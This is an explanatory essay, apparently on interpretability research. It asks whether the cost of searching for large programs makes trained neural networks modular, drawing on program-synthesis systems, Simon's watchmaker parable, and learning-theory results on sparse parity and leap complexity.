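# Does the cost of searching for large programs make trained neural networks modular?

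## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, not from instructions that a programmer wrote. Language models, image classifiers and the best Go programs are all neural networks. Engineers know how to build and train them, but know much less about how a trained network does what it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. If a trained network consists of small parts that each do one job, researchers can study the parts one at a time; otherwise, they may have to understand an enormous computation all at once.

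One argument holds that trained neural networks should be modular because finding a large program all at once takes an infeasible amount of computation, while finding small pieces one after another takes little, so training must have built the network from small pieces. The argument is appealing because it would let us draw a conclusion about a network's internal structure without inspecting it. But it combines several claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

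### Networks, training and programs

A network is built from units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. According to the interpretability company Goodfire (2026), networks have anywhere from millions to trillions of parameters, which are the weights plus a few similar quantities.

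Training starts from random weights and a measure of error called the loss. Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and write f_w(xᵢ) for what the network outputs when its weights are w. A common loss is the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f_w(xᵢ))²

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. It works out, for every weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. Then it moves all the weights a little way downhill:

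new w = old w − η · dL/dw

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights. If a change would help only in combination with several others that haven't happened yet, the slope may give little or no sign of it.

Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) gives a well-known description of training as a search through programs. A programmer writing code picks one point in the space of possible programs, while a network designer picks an architecture, which marks off a region of that space, and gradient descent then searches the region for a program that works. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) extends the comparison by defining a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which handles only a few inputs.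 The limit on inputs matters because a piece that took every input at once would just be a lookup table.

Two networks can run different programs and still give the same answer to every question. In clock arithmetic, meaning addition that wraps round at a fixed number, one network can store a table of all the answers, while another can turn each number into an angle on a circle and add the angles. Nobody could tell which program a network runs without looking inside it.

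Furman presents all this as a hypothesis and says that nobody has explained how gradient descent could do such a search efficiently. But we can state the problem using a looser sense of "search", in which every setting of the weights is a candidate. The search cost is then the number of candidates, training steps or samples a learner needs to find a solution.

### Circuits and how researchers test for them

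Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Features are the things that units or combinations of units respond to. In the image classifier they analyzed, for example, a unit that responds to dog heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. More loosely, a circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. Any random set of connections is also a subgraph, so a claim to have found a circuit needs a test showing that the subgraph carries out such a computation.

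The usual test is ablation, in which researchers remove or overwrite some units or weights and see what behaviour the network loses. Pruning goes further and permanently deletes the weights or units that matter least. Engineers use it to make networks smaller, but it can also isolate a circuit, as in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), where the aim is to keep only the connections that a particular behaviour needs.

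Regularisation is a part of training that adds a penalty to the loss for some property of the weights, most often their size. Training then minimises something like L(w) + λ · Σ w², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting network may be slightly less accurate but have smaller weights. This complicates the explanation based on search, because such a penalty might favour compact circuits even if large ones were no harder to find.

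### Three things that "modular" can mean

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its subsystems have strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. The review also says that modules are typically specialised and largely autonomous, and that modularity makes "porting" possible, which is the use of an existing module in a new system. A car battery has all of these properties, but in neural networks some often occur without the others, so they need separate names.

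A network has structural modularity when its connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. It has functional modularity when different units matter for different tasks, which ablation can show. Reuse means that one circuit does the same job in several tasks. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) treats structural and functional modularity as separate families of research and describes the relation between them as unclear.

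In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a small network that has modular wiring but no division of labour. It has two halves of 100 units each, with dense connections inside each half. Each half receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network must return one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and would need only one bit of information about the other digit, whether it is odd or even.

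Béna and Goodman controlled p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually exist. They scored structural modularity with a standard measure, Q, which compares the connections inside groups with what random wiring would produce. For this network it comes to

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

which runs from 0 when every cross-connection exists to 0.5 when none do. At Q = 0.35, which looks like a highly modular network, the halves showed little or no specialisation. Working backwards from the formula, that score still leaves about 1,800 connections in each direction, to carry a message of one bit. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only once Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with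 halves of 25 units. These are toy networks with wiring that the experimenters imposed, and nobody should carry the thresholds over to a language model. But they're enough to show that a wiring diagram can't establish on its own that the parts have separate jobs.

Separate jobs don't guarantee reuse either. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output both a + b and c + d, with each sum wrapping around at 100. A single adder, used twice, could compute both. To find the weights needed for the first sum, they froze the network's weights and trained an on/off switch for each one, with a penalty for leaving switches on. Then they deleted the weights they had found. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 2% while the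 second stayed at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice, in two separate places.

The set-up does favor separate adders, since the two sums have their own input and output units. Csordás and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they assumed that learning to send numbers to a shared adder should be easier than learning to add a second time. Anyone hoping to interpret the network can cleanly separate the two adders, but has to understand both.

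### The inference in four steps

A forum post from a 2023 research programme in AI safety, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, makes most of the argument explicitly. Guessing 20 parameters correctly in one go is exponentially harder than guessing 10 parameters twice, so training should tend to produce combinations of shallow circuits and rules of thumb, with a preference for "modularity and parallelism over depth". Spelled out in full, and with the conclusion about interpretability in view, the inference goes like this:

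1. Search cost rises steeply with the size of what a learner must find at once.
2. Splitting the target into parts cuts that cost.
3. Gradient descent is subject to both of these facts.
4. The parts remain visible in the finished network.

Step 1 follows almost directly from arithmetic for a learner that guesses blindly, so the useful evidence comes from smarter learners. Sparse parity is a good test for them. The task is to say whether the number of 1s at k hidden positions in an n-bit string is even or odd, and a learner that has found all but one of those positions still does no better than chance. Training time that climbs steeply as k grows would support step 1, while a practical learner whose training time barely grew with k would count heavily against it.

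Step 2 assumes that parts are easier to find separately, which is true only if there is partial credit, meaning a drop in the loss that rewards one part of a solution before the rest exists. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* includes this condition, since each of its two circuits reduces the loss by itself. Without partial credit, a task that divides into good parts on paper may still be as hard to learn as one with no parts. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where some skills are learnable only after more primitive ones. If a network fails to learn a hard skill alone but succeeds once the training data includes the easier skills beneath it, that is good evidence for step 2. It would be evidence against step 2 if adding the easier skills made no difference to the speed of learning.

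Step 3 is the most doubtful. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once by following a slope, so a calculation about guessing doesn't automatically apply to it. Another forum post, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, suggests why something similar should hold anyway. It describes the loss as a landscape with two craters whose floors look identical, one isolated and the other with a valley running down into it. Far more starting points lead to the crater with the valley, because a learner can fix one simple thing, get a reward for it, and then fix the next. The post also claims that structures with no such path into them are exponentially harder to reach. It gives its typical confidence as about 95%, which a footnote qualifies as "given a frame which is probably silly".

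That picture is plausible, but it needs experimental support. Step 3 gains support if gradient descent stalls on tasks without partial credit and makes progress once partial credit is added. It loses support if gradient descent readily finds large structures that have no useful intermediate stage, or if very wide networks can avoid the difficulty of searching by starting with many candidate circuits. The clock-arithmetic network described in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* is already a small complication. Its circuits formed in sequence, but often two or three appeared together or nearly so, which would be unlikely if the search were purely greedy and found one circuit at a time.

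The first three steps describe how training proceeds, while step 4 is about the trained network, so the first three could hold and step 4 still fail. Karpathy lists it as an advantage of neural networks that separately trained modules "can meld into an optimal whole" when they are joined and trained further. Something similar could happen inside a single network, with later training blurring the boundaries between circuits that formed separately. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual product of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Ablating part of a trained network would support step 4 if it removed one ability and spared the rest, and would count against it if it damaged every ability a little.

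Negative results are hard to interpret here, however. Furman points to a study that applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games. Knocking out individual transistors revealed little about the software, even though the chip was running programs. So a failure to find parts might only mean that someone looked at the wrong level. That warning is fair, but it could be used to explain away any negative result. Step 4 is testable only if "visible" means visible to a particular method with a feasible amount of effort.

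### What training might leave behind

Ideally, a neural network would learn a set of reusable circuits. The standard example is the image classifier in *Zoom In*, which uses the same edge detectors to detect wheels, faces and buildings. The opposite extreme is a monolithic solution, a computation that can't be split into parts that can be understood separately.

The remaining possibility, which gets less attention than it should, is a large collection of special-case rules. Csordás and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained on SCAN, a set of simple text commands that test whether a learner can recombine what it knows. The networks had weights devoted to particular combinations of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as all the others. Each special-case rule can be small and easy to learn, but understanding one helps little with understanding the next.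 A real network could easily contain some of all three.

If the first three steps of the search argument are right, training is unlikely to find a large monolithic solution. But the argument gives no reason to expect reusable circuits rather than special-case rules, because both are small and both can earn partial credit one at a time.

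## Why large programs are costly to find and how parts cut the cost

The first two steps of the search argument are that finding something large all at once takes a lot of work, and that splitting it into parts reduces the work. Both steps apply to any kind of search, so we can test them with arithmetic, and on software that writes other software, before asking whether gradient descent follows the same rules.

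### Counting the candidates

A computer stores a program as a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. There are 2^L different strings of L bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A 60-bit program is tiny, no longer than a seven- or eight-letter word stored as ordinary text. But the number of candidates is

2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18

and a machine that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years to get through them all.

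Now suppose the program consists of six parts of 10 bits each, and the searcher can test each part by itself. Each part has 2^10 = 1,024 candidates, so six searches cover 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 candidates. The same machine tests them in about six microseconds. For a program of L bits in m equal parts, testing each part separately reduces the number of candidates from 2^L to m · 2^(L/m).

All of this saving comes from testing each part separately. If the searcher can test only the finished program, it has to try every combination of candidates for the six parts. There are 1,024^6 of these, or 2^60, so dividing the program into parts has saved nothing. Similarly, a combination lock with six ordinary dials takes up to a million tries to open, but if each dial gives partial credit by clicking at the right digit, the lock takes at most 60.

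Partial credit helps even when it is imprecise. Suppose the test for each part lets through 32 of the 1,024 candidates, including the right one. The searcher then has to try 32^6 combinations of these, about a billion, which takes the machine one second instead of 36 years. The sizes of the parts matter more, because the number of tries depends almost entirely on the largest part that the searcher must find in one go. If the 60 bits split into ten parts of 4 bits and one part of 20, the ten small parts take 160 tries in total and the large one takes 1,048,576.

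The calculation also assumes that the searcher knows where each part begins and ends and what it should do. In a real problem, somebody has to supply that knowledge, or the searcher has to search for it too.

### Levin search and Solomonoff induction

Testing programs one after another has a practical flaw, which is that some programs never stop running. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, gets round this by running all programs side by side. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains, a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^−l(p) of the computing time. Short programs get large shares and long programs get tiny ones. The search stops when some program produces an answer that passes a check, and the total time is at most

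2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

where p is any program that solves the problem. If a 60-bit program takes a microsecond to run and check, the bound comes to about 36,500 years. For a 10-bit program it is about a millisecond.

Levin search works only if answers can be checked quickly, as in factoring, where the check is to multiply the factors. For such problems, Hutter describes it as the fastest general method, apart from a constant factor that is usually huge. Hutter also constructed an algorithm that avoids multiplying the running time by 2^l(p). It takes at most five times as long as a provable limit on the best program's running time, plus some extra terms. One of those terms still grows exponentially, but with the length of the proof that the program is correct instead of the length of the program.

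Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, applies a similar weighting to prediction. It combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data seen so far, giving shorter programs exponentially more weight. In theory it can learn any pattern that a computer could generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly, and the known approximations take exponential time.

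Neither method uses partial credit. Levin search checks only final answers, so its search time grows with the full length of the program, whether or not the program has parts. This is good support for step 1 when the search is blind, but it leaves open how much computation a better-informed search would need.

### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), an economist and one of the founders of AI, used a parable to argue for the advantage of building from parts. He wanted to explain why complex things in nature so often consist of smaller things, which consist of still smaller things.

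Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 pieces each. Customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora puts ten pieces together into a stable subassembly, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospers while Tempus goes out of business.

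Suppose the chance p of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one piece is 0.01. Tempus then adds 1,000 pieces without an interruption in about four of every 100,000 attempts, because 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004. Hora adds ten pieces without an interruption in about nine of every ten attempts. Simon combined three ratios: Hora must complete 111 assemblies for every one of Tempus's, Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. He concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

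That number is wrong, though the conclusion survives. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, gives the correct calculation, which comes from the computer scientist Tom Leighton. Adding one more piece takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and each try requires all the earlier pieces to be in place. So if S_k is the expected number of steps to assemble k pieces,

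S_k = T + T · S_(k−1), with S_0 = 0

which works out to

S_k = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

Tempus, with k = 1,000, needs 2,316,257 steps on average. Hora, with k = 10, needs about 1,174 for all 111 subassemblies. The ratio is 1,973, about half of Simon's figure. Simon's product in effect counts five steps for each of Hora's attempts, as if every attempt were interrupted, but most attempts finish and take the full ten steps.

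The formula also lets us change the number of phone calls:

| Chance of interruption per piece | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |
| 2% | about 30 billion | 1,243 | about 24 million |

When the phone never rings, Hora is slower, because joining subassemblies takes extra work. At one call per thousand pieces, his advantage is modest. It becomes enormous only when it is nearly impossible to finish a whole watch in one go. Simon chose a value of p that gives a large advantage, and he warned readers not to take the estimate seriously for biological evolution, although he thought his assumptions probably led him to underestimate the advantage of subassemblies.

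The parable illustrates why progress has to be kept, but it isn't about search. Tempus already knows how to build a watch and keeps losing his work, whereas a learner also has to discover the design. Saltzer lists this among the arguments against hierarchy that Simon left out, because the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones. The parable also gives no reason to expect reuse, because the calculation would be the same if all 111 of Hora's subassemblies were different.

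### What happens when software searches for programs

Program synthesis researchers build software that writes programs, often from a few examples of what each program should do. They have run into the exponential growth in practice and tried several ways around it.

One of these is bottom-up search, which Odena, Shi and colleagues (2020) used in *BUSTLE* for spreadsheet-style tasks on text. The search starts with the inputs and a few constants, then builds every expression of size two, then size three, and so on. It runs each expression on the examples and stores the result. If two expressions give the same results on all the examples, it keeps only one. Larger expressions can reuse any stored result, so the search never has to find the same part again.

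This helps a lot, but the number of stored results still grows exponentially because the search can't predict which of them will be useful. One test task shows why that is hard to judge. The program must count the slashes in a file path, so "/this/is/a/path" should give 4. The solution deletes the slashes and subtracts the length of what remains from the original length. The intermediate result, "thisisapath", looks nothing like the number 4.

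Some earlier systems avoided this difficulty by allowing only programs whose last step joins pieces of text together. Every correct piece then appears word for word in the desired output, so it is easy to recognize and give partial credit for. Odena and colleagues dropped that restriction and trained a small neural network to guess whether an intermediate result is part of a solution. The guesses made the search faster, so partial credit can help even when it comes from an imperfect guess. On a set of 38 tasks, the system still went through an average of about 5 million expressions per attempt, and about 1 million per successful attempt.

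*A Divide, Align & Conquer Strategy For Program Synthesis* (Witt, Dumančić and colleagues, 2023) applies decomposition to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The paper's system, BEN, first cuts each grid into objects, for example by grouping neighbouring squares of the same colour. It then matches objects in the input with objects in the output by their positions and features. Finally, it searches for a short program that turns each input object into its partner, and learns a condition for when to apply the program.

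In one puzzle, the rule consists of eight colour swaps. A search for all eight at once has to go eight steps deep, and if each step offered 11 choices, it would have 11^8 candidates, or about 214 million. BEN instead runs eight searches that are each one step deep, which would have 88 candidates in total.

Here are the results on all 400 training puzzles, with a two-minute limit on each. The comparison systems are ARGA, which also cuts grids into objects, and the brute-force system that won a public ARC contest on Kaggle.

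| System | Puzzles solved | Average candidates per puzzle | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle winner | 186 | 1,293,492 | 35 seconds |
| ARGA | 45 | 12,412 | 20 seconds |
| BEN | 90 | 3,311 | 23 seconds |

BEN solved about half as many puzzles as the Kaggle winner while testing roughly 0.3% as many candidates. Part of the winner's lead came from its 42 built-in operations, some of which its developer wrote for only one or a few puzzles. When Witt and colleagues kept only the 30 operations that matched BEN's abilities, the winner's success rate fell from 47% to below 25%, about level with BEN's 22.5%. When they removed BEN's ability to split grids into objects, it solved fewer than 12% of the puzzles.

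This case supports step 2 well, with two reservations. First, BEN tested about 390 times fewer programs than the Kaggle winner but still took two-thirds as long, partly because it ran in a slower programming language and partly because finding and matching the objects takes time. Second, people supplied much of the knowledge about where to divide the problem. They wrote the rules for what can count as an object and the list of features for comparing objects.

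Another result from the same paper gets closer to the cause. Witt and colleagues also ran two versions of an older system, Brute, on text-editing tasks. One version only accepts or rejects each candidate program, and its search grows exponentially with the size of the program. The other scores each candidate by how close its output is to the right text, and its solution times showed no exponential trend. The comparison covers only tasks that the systems solved within a minute, which may hide the worst cases. But it's strong evidence that partial credit matters by itself, since the version that scored closeness worked without anyone dividing the task into parts.

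### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that neural networks succeed because training does something like Solomonoff induction, favouring simple programs that explain the data, but with a feasible amount of computation. Furman describes the idea as common among researchers at leading AI companies.

Some of the evidence comes from looking inside networks, such as the one that does clock arithmetic by adding angles. Furman also points to less direct evidence. The same network that learns to recognize real images can memorize images with random labels, so its size alone can't explain why it does well on new images. Perhaps training finds a short program when one exists and a long table otherwise. Differently designed networks also tend to develop similar internal representations, as one might expect if training found the same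 few good programs in each case.

These observations fit the hypothesis, but other explanations could fit them too. Furman admits that they don't explain how training avoids an exponentially large search. In a reply to a critic, Furman says the puzzle is why deep learning searches such a general space of programs "and somehow doesn't drown in it".

Furman speculates that simpler programs lie on downhill paths towards more complex ones. If so, gradient descent could build up a solution gradually instead of picking it out of an enormous list. In the terms used here, most useful programs would offer partial credit along the way. This hypothesis is close to what the search argument needs to establish, so using it to support that argument risks assuming the conclusion.

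One reader of the essay raised sparse parity as a difficulty, recalling an experiment in which a network had to combine the answers to k simple image questions into a single yes or no. As the commenter remembered it, training stalled at around k = 4 when the network saw only the combined answer, but reached k = 20 when it also got the answers to the separate questions. The task divided naturally into parts in both cases, but training could exploit that division only with feedback on each part.

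Furman agreed and added an example that limits the hypothesis further. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Any reasonably fast learner that could work out such a function from examples could also break the encryption that relies on it. Gradient descent is reasonably fast, so it can't find these functions unless modern cryptography is broken. Solomonoff induction has unlimited time and would find them easily. Training therefore doesn't simply prefer short programs.

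Another commenter argued that Furman should talk about simple functions instead of short programs. The commenter reasoned that all networks of the same design are equally long, in the sense that they have the same number of weights, and that how a network handles new data depends on which function it computes. Furman answered that a network may effectively run a much smaller program than its number of weights suggests, for example if many of its units never switch on. Two networks can also compute the same function but respond differently to further training, because their gradients differ. Furman's position is stronger on modularity, because a function has no parts and only a particular way of computing it can be modular or tangled.

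A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis lab first objected that the essay used "program synthesis" in a non-standard way. Once that was cleared up, the commenter asked who would disagree with the essay, and whether anyone would expect networks to find the largest programs before smaller ones. The commenter expected networks to be about as modular as living things or artificially evolved programs, "very modular, but also with a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". This prediction is an intuition, not a measurement, but it is more careful than the one the search argument usually leads to.

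### Cheap to find and modular are different properties

Even if training does find programs that are easy to find, those programs may not be modular. The time Levin search needs to find a program depends on the program's length and running time, so a tangled program takes as long to find as a tidy one with the same length and running time.

Pressure towards short programs can favour tangled code, but it also favours reuse. Suppose a program has to swap two stored numbers, a and b. The tidy method copies a to a spare location first. A trick avoids the spare location by replacing a with a + b, then b with a − b, then a with a − b again. But after the first step a holds a sum that is only useful for the swap, and no step makes sense without the other two. Reuse shortens a program because a calculation needed five times can be stored once.

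A modular program can also be very long. Take a list of 1,000 unrelated facts of 10 bits each. Each entry is a separate part that is no use for the others. No program much shorter than 10,000 bits can reproduce the list, so Levin search would never finish in practice. But a learner that gets credit for each fact separately needs at most 1,024 tries per fact, or 1,024,000 in total.

Pseudorandom functions show that modular design doesn't make a program easy to find. The AES cipher, for example, repeats a round of a few simple operations between 10 and 14 times, so an engineer can understand it one operation at a time. But a learner that sees only inputs and outputs doesn't predict any better when it has most of the rounds right, so the modular structure doesn't help it find the program.

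A program is easy to find, then, if a search can reach it without large jumps. But small steps don't have to produce small parts. Old business software often grew through thousands of small patches, each of which fixed a real problem and helped immediately. Many of those patches changed code that other patches relied on, so the result can be nearly impossible to take apart.

The two properties coincide under fairly specific conditions. Each part has to receive credit on its own and stay largely unchanged once the learner has found it, as Hora's subassemblies do. Later parts have to use it through a few connections, without depending on its internal workings. The synthesis systems meet these conditions by design. BUSTLE stores finished results and never alters them, and BEN tests its small programs separately and joins them with if-then rules. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee these conditions,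 since it can keep adjusting the weights of a circuit that already works.

Reuse also requires that using an existing part again take less work than finding another. In bottom-up search that's nearly always true, because a stored result is available as a single ingredient. A neural network, however, has to learn the connections that carry new inputs to an old circuit and bring the results back. The network that learned addition in two separate places formed a second adder even though one was already available.

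## How costly it is for gradient descent to learn many steps at once

Gradient descent follows a slope instead of going through a list of programs, so it may need a very different amount of computation than blind guessing does. To find out how much it needs, researchers study tasks where they know exactly how many things a learner has to get right together.

### Sparse parity

The simplest of these tasks is sparse parity, the even-or-odd question about k hidden positions in an n-bit string. The mathematics is easier if we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, because the answer is then the product of the hidden bits. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the answer is

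y = x₂ · x₅ · x₉

Suppose the correct positions are 2, 5 and 9, and a learner guesses 2, 5 and 7. Its prediction multiplied by the correct answer is +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. Every bit squared is 1, so x₂ and x₅ cancel and leave x₇ · x₉. In random strings this is +1 half the time, so the learner is right half the time, the same as if it had guessed all three positions wrong. Its accuracy stays at chance until the whole set is correct.

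The difficulty is entirely in the search, since the task needs neither a large network nor a lot of data. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a construction that computes the parity of k bits with k + 1 simple on/off units. If the label is the parity of six hidden positions in a 100-bit string, there are 1,192,052,400 possible sets of positions. Each labelled example rules out about half of the sets that remain, so about 30 examples contain nearly enough information to identify the right one.

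### What a learner can find out from averages

The standard way to analyse this difficulty is the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, a learning algorithm can query only averages of quantities over all the data, not individual examples, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent works roughly this way because the slope of the loss for each weight is an average over examples, and a limited number of examples gives only an approximate average.

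*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why such averages reveal so little about parity. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, and a single query can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated things. More precisely, the squares of its correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1. If τ is 0.01, only correlations above 0.01 show up reliably, and at most 10,000 parities can have one. In general a query tests at most 1/τ² candidates, so a learner that makes T queries needs

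T / τ² ≥ (a constant) · n^k

An average over m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. With that tolerance, covering every set of three positions in a 100-bit string takes at least 17 queries, however they are chosen, and covering every set of six takes at least about 119,000.

### How gradient descent finds the hidden positions

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether real networks come close to this limit. The experiments used strings of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits with k = 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions, and 15 network configurations, some with a single unit. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of four step sizes. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), meaning n raised to at most a fixed multiple of k. The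 error barely changed for most of a run, then dropped suddenly.

Several observations suggest that gradient descent is not searching at random, even though a long wait followed by sudden success looks like random search. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs succeeded in much less than the usual time. The random starting weights largely determined how long a run took, and changing the order of the training examples made little difference. Wider networks learned faster only up to a point, whereas random search would keep speeding up with more parallel attempts.

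Barak and colleagues' explanation is that the slope contains a faint signal from the start. A unit with equal weights on all its inputs, for example, switches on when most of the bits are +1. The slope for its weight on bit i depends on the average of y · xᵢ over the examples that switch the unit on. If i is one of the hidden positions, xᵢ cancels against the xᵢ inside y and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates slightly better with small parities than with large ones, so the slopes are a little larger at the hidden positions, a difference called the Fourier gap.

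For strings of 31 bits, the exact formula for majority votes gives these sizes. The last column shows how many examples it takes to reduce the random error in an average to the size of the gap.

| Hidden positions | Slope at a hidden position | Slope elsewhere | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.00006 | about 10 million |

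Training then amplifies the signal. Barak and colleagues analyzed this in a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, where each sum contains one hidden position. The weight on each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other k − 1. With four hidden positions, doubling these weights makes them grow eight times as fast, so progress is very slow at first and then very fast. They proved that with three or more hidden positions and long enough strings, the network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time.

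The network learns the k hidden positions together rather than one by one, because their weights all grow at the same time and each depends on the others. Gradient descent can therefore learn a task that gives no partial credit, using about as much computation as checking every possible set of k positions. That is far less than trying every setting of the weights would take, and it is practical for two, three or four positions. The results support the claim that large jumps take a lot of computation, but they don't imply that every piece has to be tiny.

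The evidence for the n^O(k) rate comes from small cases, and the exponent was larger for longer strings. The computation can also go into larger batches instead of more training steps. If each step averages over about n^k examples, the hidden positions stand out after a single step.

### Leap complexity and staircase functions

Most tasks aren't all-or-nothing in this way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a measure of how much a learner has to find at once when a task also has easier parts. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses random batches of data.

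Any function of ±1 inputs can be written as a sum of products of inputs. To find its leap, put the products in some order and count how many new inputs each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest. Compare these two functions:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one new input to those before it.
- x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, because all three inputs arrive together.

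When the target is the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 3. Learning x₁ reduces the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ reduces it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ reduces it to 0. Once a network has a large weight on x₁, the x₁x₂ term gives a clear slope for the weight on x₂, which makes x₂ easy to detect. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the error stays at 1 until the learner combines all three inputs.

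Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for d evenly random inputs of which only a few matter, an ordinary network needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps if every step uses a fresh example. Each step has to update weights for all d inputs, so the total computing time is about

d^max(Leap, 2)

With 1,000 inputs, the sum would take about a thousand steps and the single product about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A product of six inputs has leap 6 and should take about d⁵ steps, but adding the product of the first three to the target as a halfway stage reduces this to d².

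Their experiments fit the conjecture. A network with 1,000 units and 50 inputs learned which three inputs mattered in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in fewer than 5,000 steps. In another experiment, the network had 100 inputs and the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen inputs. The network learned the four terms in order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The largest leap was 5, which corresponds to d⁴ steps, or 100 million. By the same formula, learning the fourteen-input product alone would take 10²⁶ steps.

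The full conjecture is not proved, but several cases are:

- Earlier work by the same group covers functions of leap 1, apart from rare exceptions with special coefficients, for very wide two-layer networks.
- For two hidden positions, standard training of a standard two-layer network needs only about d examples, according to a theorem by Glasgow that the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes. The conjecture predicts the same number.
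- For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved that about d^(Leap − 1) steps are enough for some targets built up in stages, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The proof assumes inputs drawn from a bell curve and a two-layer network. It also modifies the training by fitting one layer at a time and limiting the size of the weights.
- They proved a matching lower bound of d^Leap queries for ±1 inputs, but only for learners that ask how well the labels correlate with functions of their choice.

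Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, closed part of the remaining gap by proving a lower bound for SGD itself. When the inputs follow a bell curve and the target multiplies k smooth functions, each depending on a different hidden direction in the input, standard SGD needs at least about d^(k − 1) steps for k of two or more, where d is the number of inputs. The proof assumes that rare, extreme gradients don't dominate training and that the network's first layer is narrow compared with d. The bound holds because the gradient is so weak compared with the random noise that the weights mostly drift at random, and in a space with many dimensions they almost never drift towards the right directions.

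They also proved that no two-layer network of reasonable width can learn certain rapidly oscillating functions in a practical number of steps, if training uses small steps and a simple loss based on correlation. This holds even if each unit computes a sine and the target is a single sine, which one unit could represent.

However, learning in stages doesn't have to produce separate parts. In the proof by Abbe and colleagues, the units that learn the first inputs also learn the later ones, and end with equally large weights on all of them. Gradient descent builds the solution in stages, but the stages don't correspond to separate groups of units. The first three steps of the search argument therefore hold in this case, but the fourth fails.

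### Composing many steps

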